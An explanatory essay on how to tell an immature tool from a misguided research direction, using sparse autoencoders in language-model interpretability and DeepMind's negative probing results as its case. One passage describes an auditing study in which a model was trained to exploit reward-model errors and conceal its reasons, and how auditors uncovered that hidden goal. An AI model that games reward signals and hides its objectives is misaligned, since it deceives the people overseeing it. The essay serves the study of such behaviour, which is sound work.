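# Telling immature tools from misguided research directions after disappointing results

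## The problem: a tool arrives and disappoints

Researchers sometimes organise years of work around a tool that does not exist yet, because they expect it to make a line of research productive. When the tool arrives, it may do less than they hoped. They then have to decide whether to keep improving it or put their effort elsewhere, and a good decision depends on knowing why it fell short. Four reasons are common: the tool is an early version, the tests were wrong, the assumption behind the work is false, or somebody promised too much.

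The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a recent, well-documented example. It is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its builders hoped that people would be able to understand the entries. Much of the field of interpretability, which studies what goes on inside such models, focused on SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a far simpler method had outperformed SAEs on a practical task, and the team turned to other work.

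### Why anyone wanted the tool

A language model cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called activations. In some layers, each activation is the output of a single neuron. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, an experimenter can easily record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

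Individual neurons in language models are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire learns very little about what the model is doing. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are the norm in language models.

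The leading account of why they occur is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The hypothesis is that a model represents each feature (roughly, a property of the input that it keeps track of) as a direction in the space of its activations, and that it represents more features than it has neurons. Some neurons must then serve several features, by the pigeonhole principle, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. This is possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if the features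 are sparse, meaning that any piece of text contains only a few of them.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important on separate axes and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The networks were trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. They were also unsure how to define a feature. They considered three definitions and worked with "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron", which they admitted is slightly circular.

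Neurons can also have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains one of four equally likely features, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. The neuron that fires for Korean text and citations is therefore what we would expect under superposition, but it does not prove that superposition is the cause.

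### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model's activations really are sums of a few directions from a large hidden set, one could try to recover the set. An SAE does this in two steps, an encoder and a decoder, and a loss function trains both. The notation here follows Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Let **z** be the list of *d* activations for one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list of *m* numbers:

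$$h(\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}\,W_{enc} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the *m* entries is a latent, and on most inputs most latents are at zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up one learned direction per active latent, each in proportion to the latent's value:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = h(\mathbf{z})\,W_{dec} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

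Training adjusts the weights so as to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{z}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h(\mathbf{z}) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is α times the sum of the latents' values, which penalizes every active latent.

An example with two activations and three latents shows how the terms of the loss can conflict. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), the encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. For **z** = (2, 0.4), the dot products with the three directions are 2, −0.88 and −1.52, so the latents after ReLU are (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), which misses the second coordinate by 0.4. The squared error is therefore 0.16, and the total loss is 0.16 + 2α. Another encoder could have produced the latents (2.3, 0.5, 0), which reconstruct **z**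 exactly and give a loss of 2.8α. With α = 0.1, the exact reconstruction has the lower loss, at 0.28 against 0.36. With α = 0.5, the reconstruction from one latent has the lower loss, at 1.16 against 1.40.

Whoever trains the SAE chooses α, which sets how much of the model's state to give up for a shorter description. The missing 0.4 may have been harmless noise, but if it was a faint trace of another feature, the SAE has discarded that feature. The penalty also tends to make trained latents too low. With α = 0.5, for example, lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.75 reduces the loss a little further, to about 1.10. Shu and colleagues describe this shrinkage and a later design, the gated SAE, that was meant to remove it. Shrinkage is a good example of a fault in one version of the tool rather than in the idea behind it.

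Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion sets of activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on them. They studied one with 4,096 entries closely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) says the method needs "only unlabelled model activations". A large part of the appeal is that nobody has to say beforehand what to look for. Once the dictionary exists, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a latent fires and writes down what they have in common.

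Researchers can also use the dictionary to intervene on the model, which is called steering. While the model runs, they can add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, or hold the latent at a chosen value, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the latent's description. Bricken and colleagues listed this kind of predictable control among the things a good decomposition would make possible.

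The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards short, accurate descriptions of a model's activations. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. It is a further assumption that short, accurate descriptions will be made of such features, and a low loss is no evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE was working, but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

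### The test of March 2025

In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do basic research on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later reported the team's change of course in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so they chose a downstream task that people care about for its own sake and can describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that a promising tool should already make something new possible. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. The label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied.

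A result on such a task means little without a baseline, the simpler or older method that the new tool has to beat. The baseline here was a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, **w** · **z** + *b*, using weights learned from labelled examples, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the sum is high enough. A dense probe can use every activation. For the SAE, the team trained the same kind of classifier on the latents, but let it use only one latent, or a small number *k* of them.

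Smith and colleagues expected the dense probe to do better on data like its training data, since it learns from labels and the SAE does not. They expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar data. A dense probe is flexible enough to pick up accidental patterns, such as a difference in punctuation between two datasets, which fail when the data change. They thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would have to rely on the meaning. They therefore built an out-of-distribution set from different sources, with kinds of disguised prompt that were not in the training set. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 out of distribution, with activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

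The dense probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 out of distribution. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

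The team suspected that its SAEs' training data, ordinary text formatted as user prompts, contained too little conversation. It trained them further on real chat data, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Retraining from scratch on chat data did no better than the extra training, and several other variations made no clear difference.

The team also trained a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$, in place of the original activations. Performance fell by at most 0.0024 on data like the training data, but out of distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the further-trained ones. So the SAE discards something that matters for recognising harmful intent, like the missing 0.4 in the toy example but on a larger scale, and this hurts the probe mainly when the data differ from the training data.

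The SAEs did have one success. While inspecting latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that fired on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar accidental differences from the data before the final comparison, so the dense probe benefited from a clean-up that the SAE had made possible. The team thought it could probably have found the problems in other ways, given more time.

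Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, at least for the short term. They gave up the hope that SAEs would make models easy to understand with a little extra work, but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling data and behaviour. They did not advise everyone to stop, and said they might return to the research if someone made real progress on the core problems. They found this experiment disheartening but not enough to justify the decision alone. Other groups had also reported negative results, including Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Smith and colleagues said they did not know whether the remaining faults were permanent, because it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

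### Four explanations

The core assumption behind SAEs is that a model's activations are, to a good approximation, sums of a few directions from a larger fixed set, and that these directions correspond to concepts people can understand and use. The explanations differ on whether this is true, and they lead to different forecasts and different work.

| Explanation | What it claims | What it predicts for the next version | What it would have researchers do |
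|---|---|---|---|
| Immature tool | The core assumption is true and the test is fair. The tool falls short because of faults that better versions, or better parts around it, would remove. | A version that repairs a known fault does better on the same task against the same baseline. | Name the faults, repair them, and repeat the test unchanged. |
| Faulty test | The tool already has the ability in question, but the task, data, baseline or score fails to register it. | Even a better version scores poorly on the old test. On a corrected test the present version already does well. | Leave the tool alone for now and repair the test. |
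| False core assumption | The claim about the world that every tool of this kind depends on is false. | Proxy metrics such as reconstruction error may go on improving, but downstream results level off short of the goal. Related tools level off too. | Test the assumption directly, and move effort to tools that do not need it. |
| Over-promise | The tool does something of value, but people expected more than the evidence supported. | Modest gains in the uses it already has, and nothing close to the original promise. | Restate the claim, keep the tool for its proven uses, and set the budget to match. |

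Over-promise is about people's expectations, so it can occur even when the tool has no faults. In the discussion under the post by Smith and colleagues, one researcher wrote that they had always treated SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering", with some link to the model's mechanisms, and had little to revise. On this view, anyone who had counted on SAEs for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation was right to be disappointed.

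Smith and colleagues listed several possible causes, which fall under different rows of the table. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, or its dictionary may lack some of them. Either would make it an immature tool. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as faithfully as meaningful ones, in which case even a good SAE would not make a sparse probe more likely to use the meaningful ones. That would be a problem with how the team used the SAE, and someone could try to fix it by pruning the misleading latents.

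Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. This possibility is awkward because it supports two rows at once. If even a perfect SAE would fail to isolate a concept that people badly want, that counts against the core assumption, or at least its second part. But harmful intent may instead be a vague notion that depends on the values of whoever wrote the labels, which would make it a poor test. Smith and colleagues noted a problem with that reading, because a linear probe learned the notion from one set of labels and applied it almost perfectly to another. They guessed that several of the causes were at work together.

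### Why one failed test cannot choose between them

The difficulty is much older than language models. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction out of it he has to add other assumptions, about his instruments for instance. Write *H* for the hypothesis, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ for the added assumptions and *O* for the predicted observation:

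$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

If *O* fails to occur, it follows only that at least one member of the group is false, not which one. Duhem's example was the theory that light consists of particles. Together with certain assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, it implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Most physicists took this to refute the particle theory, but Duhem pointed out that they could have kept it and changed the assumptions about how matter acts on the particles. He wrote that a watchmaker can take a watch apart and examine each wheel, but a physicist whose theory has gone wrong is more like a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from symptoms of the whole body.

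DeepMind predicted that a probe on a few latents would do well on unfamiliar prompts, ideally better than a dense probe. The prediction relied on the core assumption, but also on assumptions that this particular SAE had found the right directions in layer 20 of this model; that harmful intent, as labelled, was a simple function of a few of those directions; that limiting the probe to a few latents would favour meaningful patterns over accidental ones; and that the datasets had no hidden quirks. When the prediction failed, any of these could have been wrong. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues came to doubt one of them, as they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

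Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended it well beyond physics, arguing that we can test our statements about the world against experience "only as a corporate body". He held that we can keep any statement as true, whatever happens, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere in our beliefs. A defender of SAEs could therefore blame the training data after the next failure, the choice of layer after that, and so on indefinitely. A critic could likewise attribute every success to an easy task.

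These moves need not be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the philosopher Larry Laudan's reply that a belief can be logically possible to keep without being reasonable to keep. Deductive logic alone cannot identify the faulty assumption, but it often can when combined with the ordinary principles of scientific reasoning. The entry also gives the Quinean answer that those principles belong to the same web of beliefs and are open to revision too. Laudan's point is enough for deciding what to do about a disappointing tool, since the people who disagree about SAEs agree that controls and fair comparisons are good.

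A reasonable judgment can still be wrong, however. The same entry describes how nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune where the calculations placed it. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. The two cases looked much alike when the predictions failed, and astronomers could tell them apart by looking for the proposed planet.

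Duhem wrote that a physicist who blames one hypothesis is relying on all the others, and that his conclusion is only as good as his confidence in them. So one should check the others separately, and DeepMind's experiment already did some of this. The near-perfect dense probe shows that layer 20 contains information about harmful intent and that the labels are consistent enough to learn, which rules out the wrong layer and hopeless labels as excuses. It doesn't show that harmful intent is a single feature, because the direction a probe finds may be a blend of many concepts. The probe on the reconstruction shows that the SAE loses relevant information, which is a definite fault of these SAEs, though a better SAE might lose less.

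The result of the extra training on chat data is harder to interpret. It closed half the gap, so immaturity explains part of the shortfall, which counts against the view that SAEs were simply a finished failure. But the figure is compatible both with an optimist's expectation that the next repair will close more of the gap and with a pessimist's view that this was the easy half and the core assumption accounts for the rest. It is also compatible with a mixture in which the tool is immature, the core assumption holds for some concepts and fails for others, the task suits supervised methods, and people expected too much. Each explanation could account for part of the shortfall, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against another.

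### What exactly would be misguided?

Disputes about disappointing tools often go wrong because people apply the word "misguided" to different things. They may mean a version of the tool, in this case the particular SAEs that DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2, or a family of tools, such as SAEs and their close relatives. They may mean the research direction, which for SAEs is trying to understand models by breaking their activations down into a fixed set of readable concepts. Or they may mean the goal, which is to understand a model's internals well enough to use that knowledge.

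Smith and colleagues gave a different verdict at each level. They were sure that the current version of SAEs was far from capturing a true set of concepts. They were pessimistic about the family, in which they included variants known as transcoders and crosscoders, and thought it unlikely to transform the field any time soon and plausible that it never would. They were undecided about the direction, writing that it was unclear whether the "true concepts" exist at all. They did not doubt the goal, and still called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem. The work they turned to, such as comparing models with one another and studying models deliberately built to deceive, serves the same goal.

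A disappointing result is weaker evidence against each level further up this list. A poor version is some evidence against its family, but the family includes versions that nobody has built yet, and a direction may have other families of tools. Even if the direction fails, there may be another way to reach the goal. In this experiment, the result that counted against the SAE was rather good news for the goal, because a linear probe, which is much simpler and takes little compute, could detect harmful intent from a model's activations almost without error. The team expected that such probes could already be used to monitor frontier models inexpensively.

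## Establish what was promised and what was delivered

Over-promise is the easiest of the four explanations for a disappointing tool to check, because the check only requires reading. It makes sense to check it first, since a result can only fall short of some expectation. Once the result is known, supporters can easily remember expecting little, and critics can remember bigger claims than anyone made. The promise therefore has to come from dated statements published before the result.

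### Writing the promise down

A usable record shows who made each statement and when, how firmly they made it ("may", "we hope" and "we show" express different levels of commitment), what conditions they attached, and what would count as failure. It also separates the builders' own statements from what others wrote about the tool.

The promises made about SAEs in 2023 and 2024 came in three strengths. The strongest was that an SAE finds the model's true units of thought. A more modest one was that it beats existing methods on useful tasks, and the most modest was that it helps researchers explore.

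The strongest promise was made only as a possibility. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* suggested that "we may be able to recover the network's features". Bricken and colleagues were more careful a month later. They asked whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and they declined to take a side, though they thought that finding similar features in two separate models pointed towards the first answer.

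Bricken and colleagues listed six things that a good decomposition would allow, among them monitoring a network for a particular feature, showing that the network relies on a given property when it produces an output, and designing inputs that produce a chosen output. For this to work, they said, people would have to be able to interpret both when a feature is active and what it does, and the features together would have to account for a significant part of the layer's work. They did not compare SAEs with competing methods in the list, so readers could not tell from it whether SAEs would be better at monitoring than what already existed.

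In its 2023 public summary of the same research, Anthropic wrote that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science". If only engineering remained, the core assumption was more or less safe, and any later shortfall would be due to an immature tool. Anthropic also hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside. The technical paper was less confident. Bricken and colleagues wrote that even if SAEs fully solved superposition, at least one more fundamental barrier would remain, which was to get from millions of microscopic findings to an understanding of the whole model.

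In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They hoped that features like those the SAEs found might eventually show reliably whether a model is lying, or help to detect and stop very harmful behaviour such as assistance with biological weapons. They immediately added that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included "The Next Five Hurdles", a note by Chris Olah, who leads this line of research.

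The most modest promise was worded as an observation. Bricken and colleagues reported that their features had surprised them. For example, they had not expected a small model to distinguish several kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

### Forecasts made before the result

Promises come from people with a stake in the tool, so it helps to have numerical expectations from someone else. For SAEs, Stephen Casper, a researcher who has argued for years that interpretability must prove itself on practical tasks, published ten forecasts on 5 May 2024 about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, reproduces them with their probabilities. The outcomes in the table are those Casper (2024) assigned in *EIS XIII* on the day the paper appeared.

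| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People look at the inputs that activate latents and judge whether they seem coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2. The team turns hand-picked latents up or down to test their interpretation | 95% | Yes |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tuning a model through its SAE beats standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No |
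| 5. Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data did not exercise | 20% | No |
| 6. The team finds and fixes a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| 7. The team finds and fixes a fault that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| 8. High reconstruction error reveals anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| 9. Adversarial training that perturbs the SAE's latents | 10% | No |
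| 10. Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Everything Casper had given a probability above 50% happened and nothing else did, but he still concluded that the paper had underperformed. His scoring rule gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it did not do, where *p* was his probability. The total is therefore the number of items achieved minus the number expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

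A shortfall of three quarters of an item is small. If we treat the forecasts as independent, Casper's forecasts implied about a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen, and the pattern that occurred was the most likely of all 1,024 possible patterns, at about 25%. A paper can score below zero even when it does what the forecaster thought most likely, because small chances of something impressive add up. So the score is weak evidence of disappointment, and it is no evidence that Anthropic had promised more than it delivered, since the expectations were Casper's.

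The forecasts are more useful for showing which results Casper would count as evidence that SAEs were competitive with other techniques. He wrote in advance that the first three items had precedents and would not show this. For several of the others he named the competitor, such as data screening for item 6 and an autoencoder without the sparsity for item 8. When he later complained that the paper lacked baselines, he was applying a standard he had already set. One commenter asked whether the paper's steering demonstrations didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that a fair test would begin with a list of edits fixed beforehand, whereas these edits suited the latents the team had found. He added that the paper did not compare them with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

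In forecasts about a single paper, a team that never tried an experiment scores the same as one that tried and failed. The question on Manifold partly fixed this problem by allowing a full year and accepting evidence from anyone, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025, after its creator presumed that was the answer and waited a few days for objections. But the question required eight of the ten items, and so at least five of the seven hard ones, of which Casper had expected one on average in the original paper. A "no" is therefore consistent with anywhere from three to seven successes. Asking whether *any* of the seven hard items had happened would have been far more informative.

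Casper also accused Anthropic of overselling. He objected to headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and he linked the company's publicity to a policy memo that treated the black-box problem of AI as resolved. Commenters answered that a16z, a venture capital firm, had written the memo and that Anthropic had not made that claim. One quoted Olah, who had told the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead", though the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought that strong headlines had contributed to the misconception. The written record mostly supports the commenters on the technical papers, but it gives Casper more support on the 2023 announcement, because a reader told that only engineering remains may reasonably conclude that the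 science is finished.

### What SAEs delivered

The engineering promise was met eight months after the paper on a one-layer model, when Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents responded to one concept across several languages, and even in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. But about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

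The evidence on true units is thinner. Bricken and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their random starting point, gave each its own dictionary, and matched every latent to its closest counterpart in the other model. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the latents were more repeatable. But the two models had the same design and training data, and Bricken and colleagues called similarity between such models the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. A true set of units would also have to be complete. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features in Sonnet, had no estimate of the total, and expected that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training Sonnet did.

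Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison of latents and simple probes on useful tasks. For a few concepts, they built a probe from the handful of positive and negative examples that had led them to a latent, by subtracting the average activity on one group from that on the other. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases they could not steer the model with them, even where steering with the latent had worked. They said it remained to be seen whether the latents' advantage was compelling in practice.

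This result and DeepMind's, in which a linear probe beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, can both be right if SAEs help when labels are scarce and add little when they are plentiful. DeepMind's probe learned from thousands of labelled prompts and Anthropic's from a handful. DeepMind also measured detection, while Anthropic measured steering and readability. Helping when labels are scarce would be a real use for SAEs, but a much narrower one than people hoped for in 2023. Smith and colleagues also pointed to other groups' negative results on steering and on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Most of the successes they knew of that included a clear comparison with baselines came from niche settings, such as recognising a *regex* (a pattern programmers use to search text). They wrote that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat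 other methods.

The auditing game of March 2025 is the best-known case of SAEs contributing to something close to their safety purpose. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it. They first invented 52 errors that a reward model (a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training) might make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 errors through artificial documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons. The model also exploited the other five. This was good evidence that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, because nothing else linked the 52 behaviours.

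Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. After an open-ended period, the organisers told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded. Their techniques included ordinary conversation, writing the start of the model's answer so that it would go on to reveal a secret, and SAEs. The SAEs showed that the model associated its odd behaviours with training data about reward-model errors. Finding those documents in the training data was the decisive step, and the one team without access to the data failed.

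Simpler methods were therefore present in the game, but the game did not separate their contribution from that of the SAEs. To do so, the organisers would have needed teams with the same data and skills, some with an SAE and some without. Marks and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams, and noted that a real model's problems may not trace back to a small, telltale set of documents. Sam Marks added in the discussion that when the model was given an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed information about the errors. If outputs are independent, a researcher who reads 100 of them has a 91% chance of seeing at least one such leak (1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰). The researcher might not recognise the leak as the key to the puzzle, but any claim for the SAE has to be measured against methods this simple, which makes the lack of a separate comparison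 more important.

The game is still a good format, and Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind team, called it one of the best ways so far to test how useful such techniques are. But the organisers had planted the problem, which makes the game weaker evidence of delivery. Potts (2025) considered real problems in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He strongly supports the field, but wrote that August that interpretability had not really come close to its goal of making AI safer. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and corrected it through further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one was warned of the problem or found the fix by studying the model's internals. Potts was judging interpretability in general, so his verdict covers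 SAEs only as one method among many.

### Setting the promise aside

To learn something about the tool itself, ignore the promise and ask whether the tool improves on what it replaced. Let *P* be the promised performance on some task, *T* what the tool achieves, and *B* what the older method achieves at a comparable cost. Then

$$P - T = (P - B) - (T - B)$$

Disappointment equals the promised improvement minus the actual improvement. Suppose the older method finds 60 of 100 faults and the new tool was promised to find 95. If the tool finds 70, the disappointment is 25 but the improvement is 10, and over-promise describes the situation well. If it finds 55, the improvement is −5. A lower promise would have reduced the disappointment, but it would not have made the tool worth adopting for this task. The explanation for the worse result must then be an immature tool, a faulty test or a false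 core assumption.

Whether SAEs are an improvement depends on what they replace. Their latents are better than individual neurons as units for describing a model's internals. Anthropic reports that a blinded human evaluator rated the latents of the one-layer model much more interpretable than its neurons. The latents also did better in a second test, in which one language model described each unit and another tried to predict from the description when the unit would fire. Someone disappointed that these units turned out to be incomplete and somewhat blurred may have expected too much.

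SAEs do worse than linear probes, the baseline to beat, at detecting harmful intent, and over-promising cannot explain that result. For audits, we won't know whether SAEs help or hurt until somebody runs the auditing game with and without them. Differences in compute make each of these comparisons harder, because an SAE needs a great deal of compute before its first use and can then serve many tasks, while a probe needs little but has to be trained again for each new concept. Casper acknowledged this difficulty for model editing, and rightly added that it does not remove the need for baselines.

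### Why a trough does not predict a recovery

People often place a disappointing tool on the hype cycle, a curve popularised by the consulting firm Gartner. Expectations for a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb more gradually to a plateau of productive use. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a defence of SAEs by agarriga, describes their history as a hype cycle. Because the curve rises again after the trough, people can be tempted to treat disappointment as good news.

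The inference fails even if every successful technology follows the curve. Consider tools that start with high hopes. Let *R* mean that a tool becomes widely useful in the end, and *D* that it disappoints along the way. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(\neg R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \neg R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}$$

A tool that began with high hopes and never becomes useful is certain to disappoint, so *P*(*D* | ¬*R*) is 1. Since *P*(*D* | *R*) is at most 1, the fraction in the middle never exceeds 1, and a disappointment can never raise the odds of eventual success. In an invented example, 30 of 100 tools that began with high hopes eventually succeed, 20 of them after disappointing results. The 70 failures also disappoint, so 20 of the 90 disappointing tools succeed, and the chance of success after a disappointment drops from 30% to 22%.

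The curve as usually drawn has no branch for technologies that fall and never recover. Using it as evidence requires knowing what share of the technologies in a trough later recovered, counted from lists made at the time. Lists compiled afterwards overrepresent survivors because people remember the recoveries. Potts gives such a list of fields that people once dismissed and later found essential, including neural networks, number theory and information theory. It supports his conclusion that one should be hesitant to dismiss a field outright, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a given field is to recover, because it omits the dismissed fields that remained obscure.

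### Lowering the promise afterwards

The opposite error is to shrink the promise until whatever the tool has done counts as success. Suppose a supporter responds to the DeepMind result by saying that SAEs were always meant for exploration, never to compete with probes. We can check this against the dated statements. The reply would be fair about the strongest promise, on which Bricken and colleagues had taken no side. Templeton and colleagues also disclaimed any proof of usefulness for safety at the time, rather than retreating to that position later. But in October 2023, the builders' stated hopes included monitoring and predictable steering. Someone who now speaks only of exploration should acknowledge having given up part of what the builders hoped for.

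It is reasonable to lower an expectation when the evidence calls for it, provided that people do it openly and accept the consequences, including asking for a smaller budget. Smith and colleagues did this when they separated the ambitious aim of finding a model's canonical concepts from the pragmatic aim of finding a useful approximation. If an approximation is enough, it may be worth accepting lower-quality SAEs that cost much less to train, or trying other ways of grouping features. They also reasoned that the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense while SAEs looked capable of transforming the rest of interpretability. Since that now seemed less likely, they suspected that the field had invested too much.

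The smaller promise must also be possible to falsify, which is difficult for exploration because anyone who browses thousands of latents will find something interesting. DeepMind's one success with SAEs, cleaning up its datasets, shows the problem. The team cited evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that simpler methods could do this job about as well. The remaining claim is that SAEs save time. To test it, someone could plant known faults in a set of datasets, give half of a group of researchers an SAE and the other half their usual tools, and count the faults each half finds in an afternoon. They would need to write down beforehand how large a difference would justify training the SAE.

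## Check whether the test was fair

SAEs lost to a linear probe on a task that DeepMind had chosen for its practical value. A bad test can give a good tool and a poor one the same disappointing score, so researchers should check the test before blaming the tool or the idea behind it. It helps to ask whether there was any reason to expect the tool to win, whether a perfect version would score well, and whether a useless version would score badly. Laboratory scientists call the last two checks positive and negative controls.

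### Was the task one the tool should win?

DeepMind tested a single concept, harmful intent, so the loss could have been peculiar to that concept. Kantamneni and colleagues had already run a much broader comparison. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. Like DeepMind, they mainly used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The two teams also shared members, including Nanda, so the results are not fully independent.

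For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on those latents. The baselines were a linear probe on the original activations (logistic regression) and four other standard classifiers. To imitate a practitioner who has to pick a method before seeing the test data, they chose the method with the best validation score on each dataset and recorded its performance on separate test examples, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower when SAE probes were available.

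An SAE could lose this comparison for a reason unrelated to its quality. *Position* points out that an SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can lose information about a concept but can't add any. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough classifier, the activations are always at least as good as the latents. An SAE should therefore have its best chance when labels are few or misleading, because a dictionary of meaningful entries could narrow the search.

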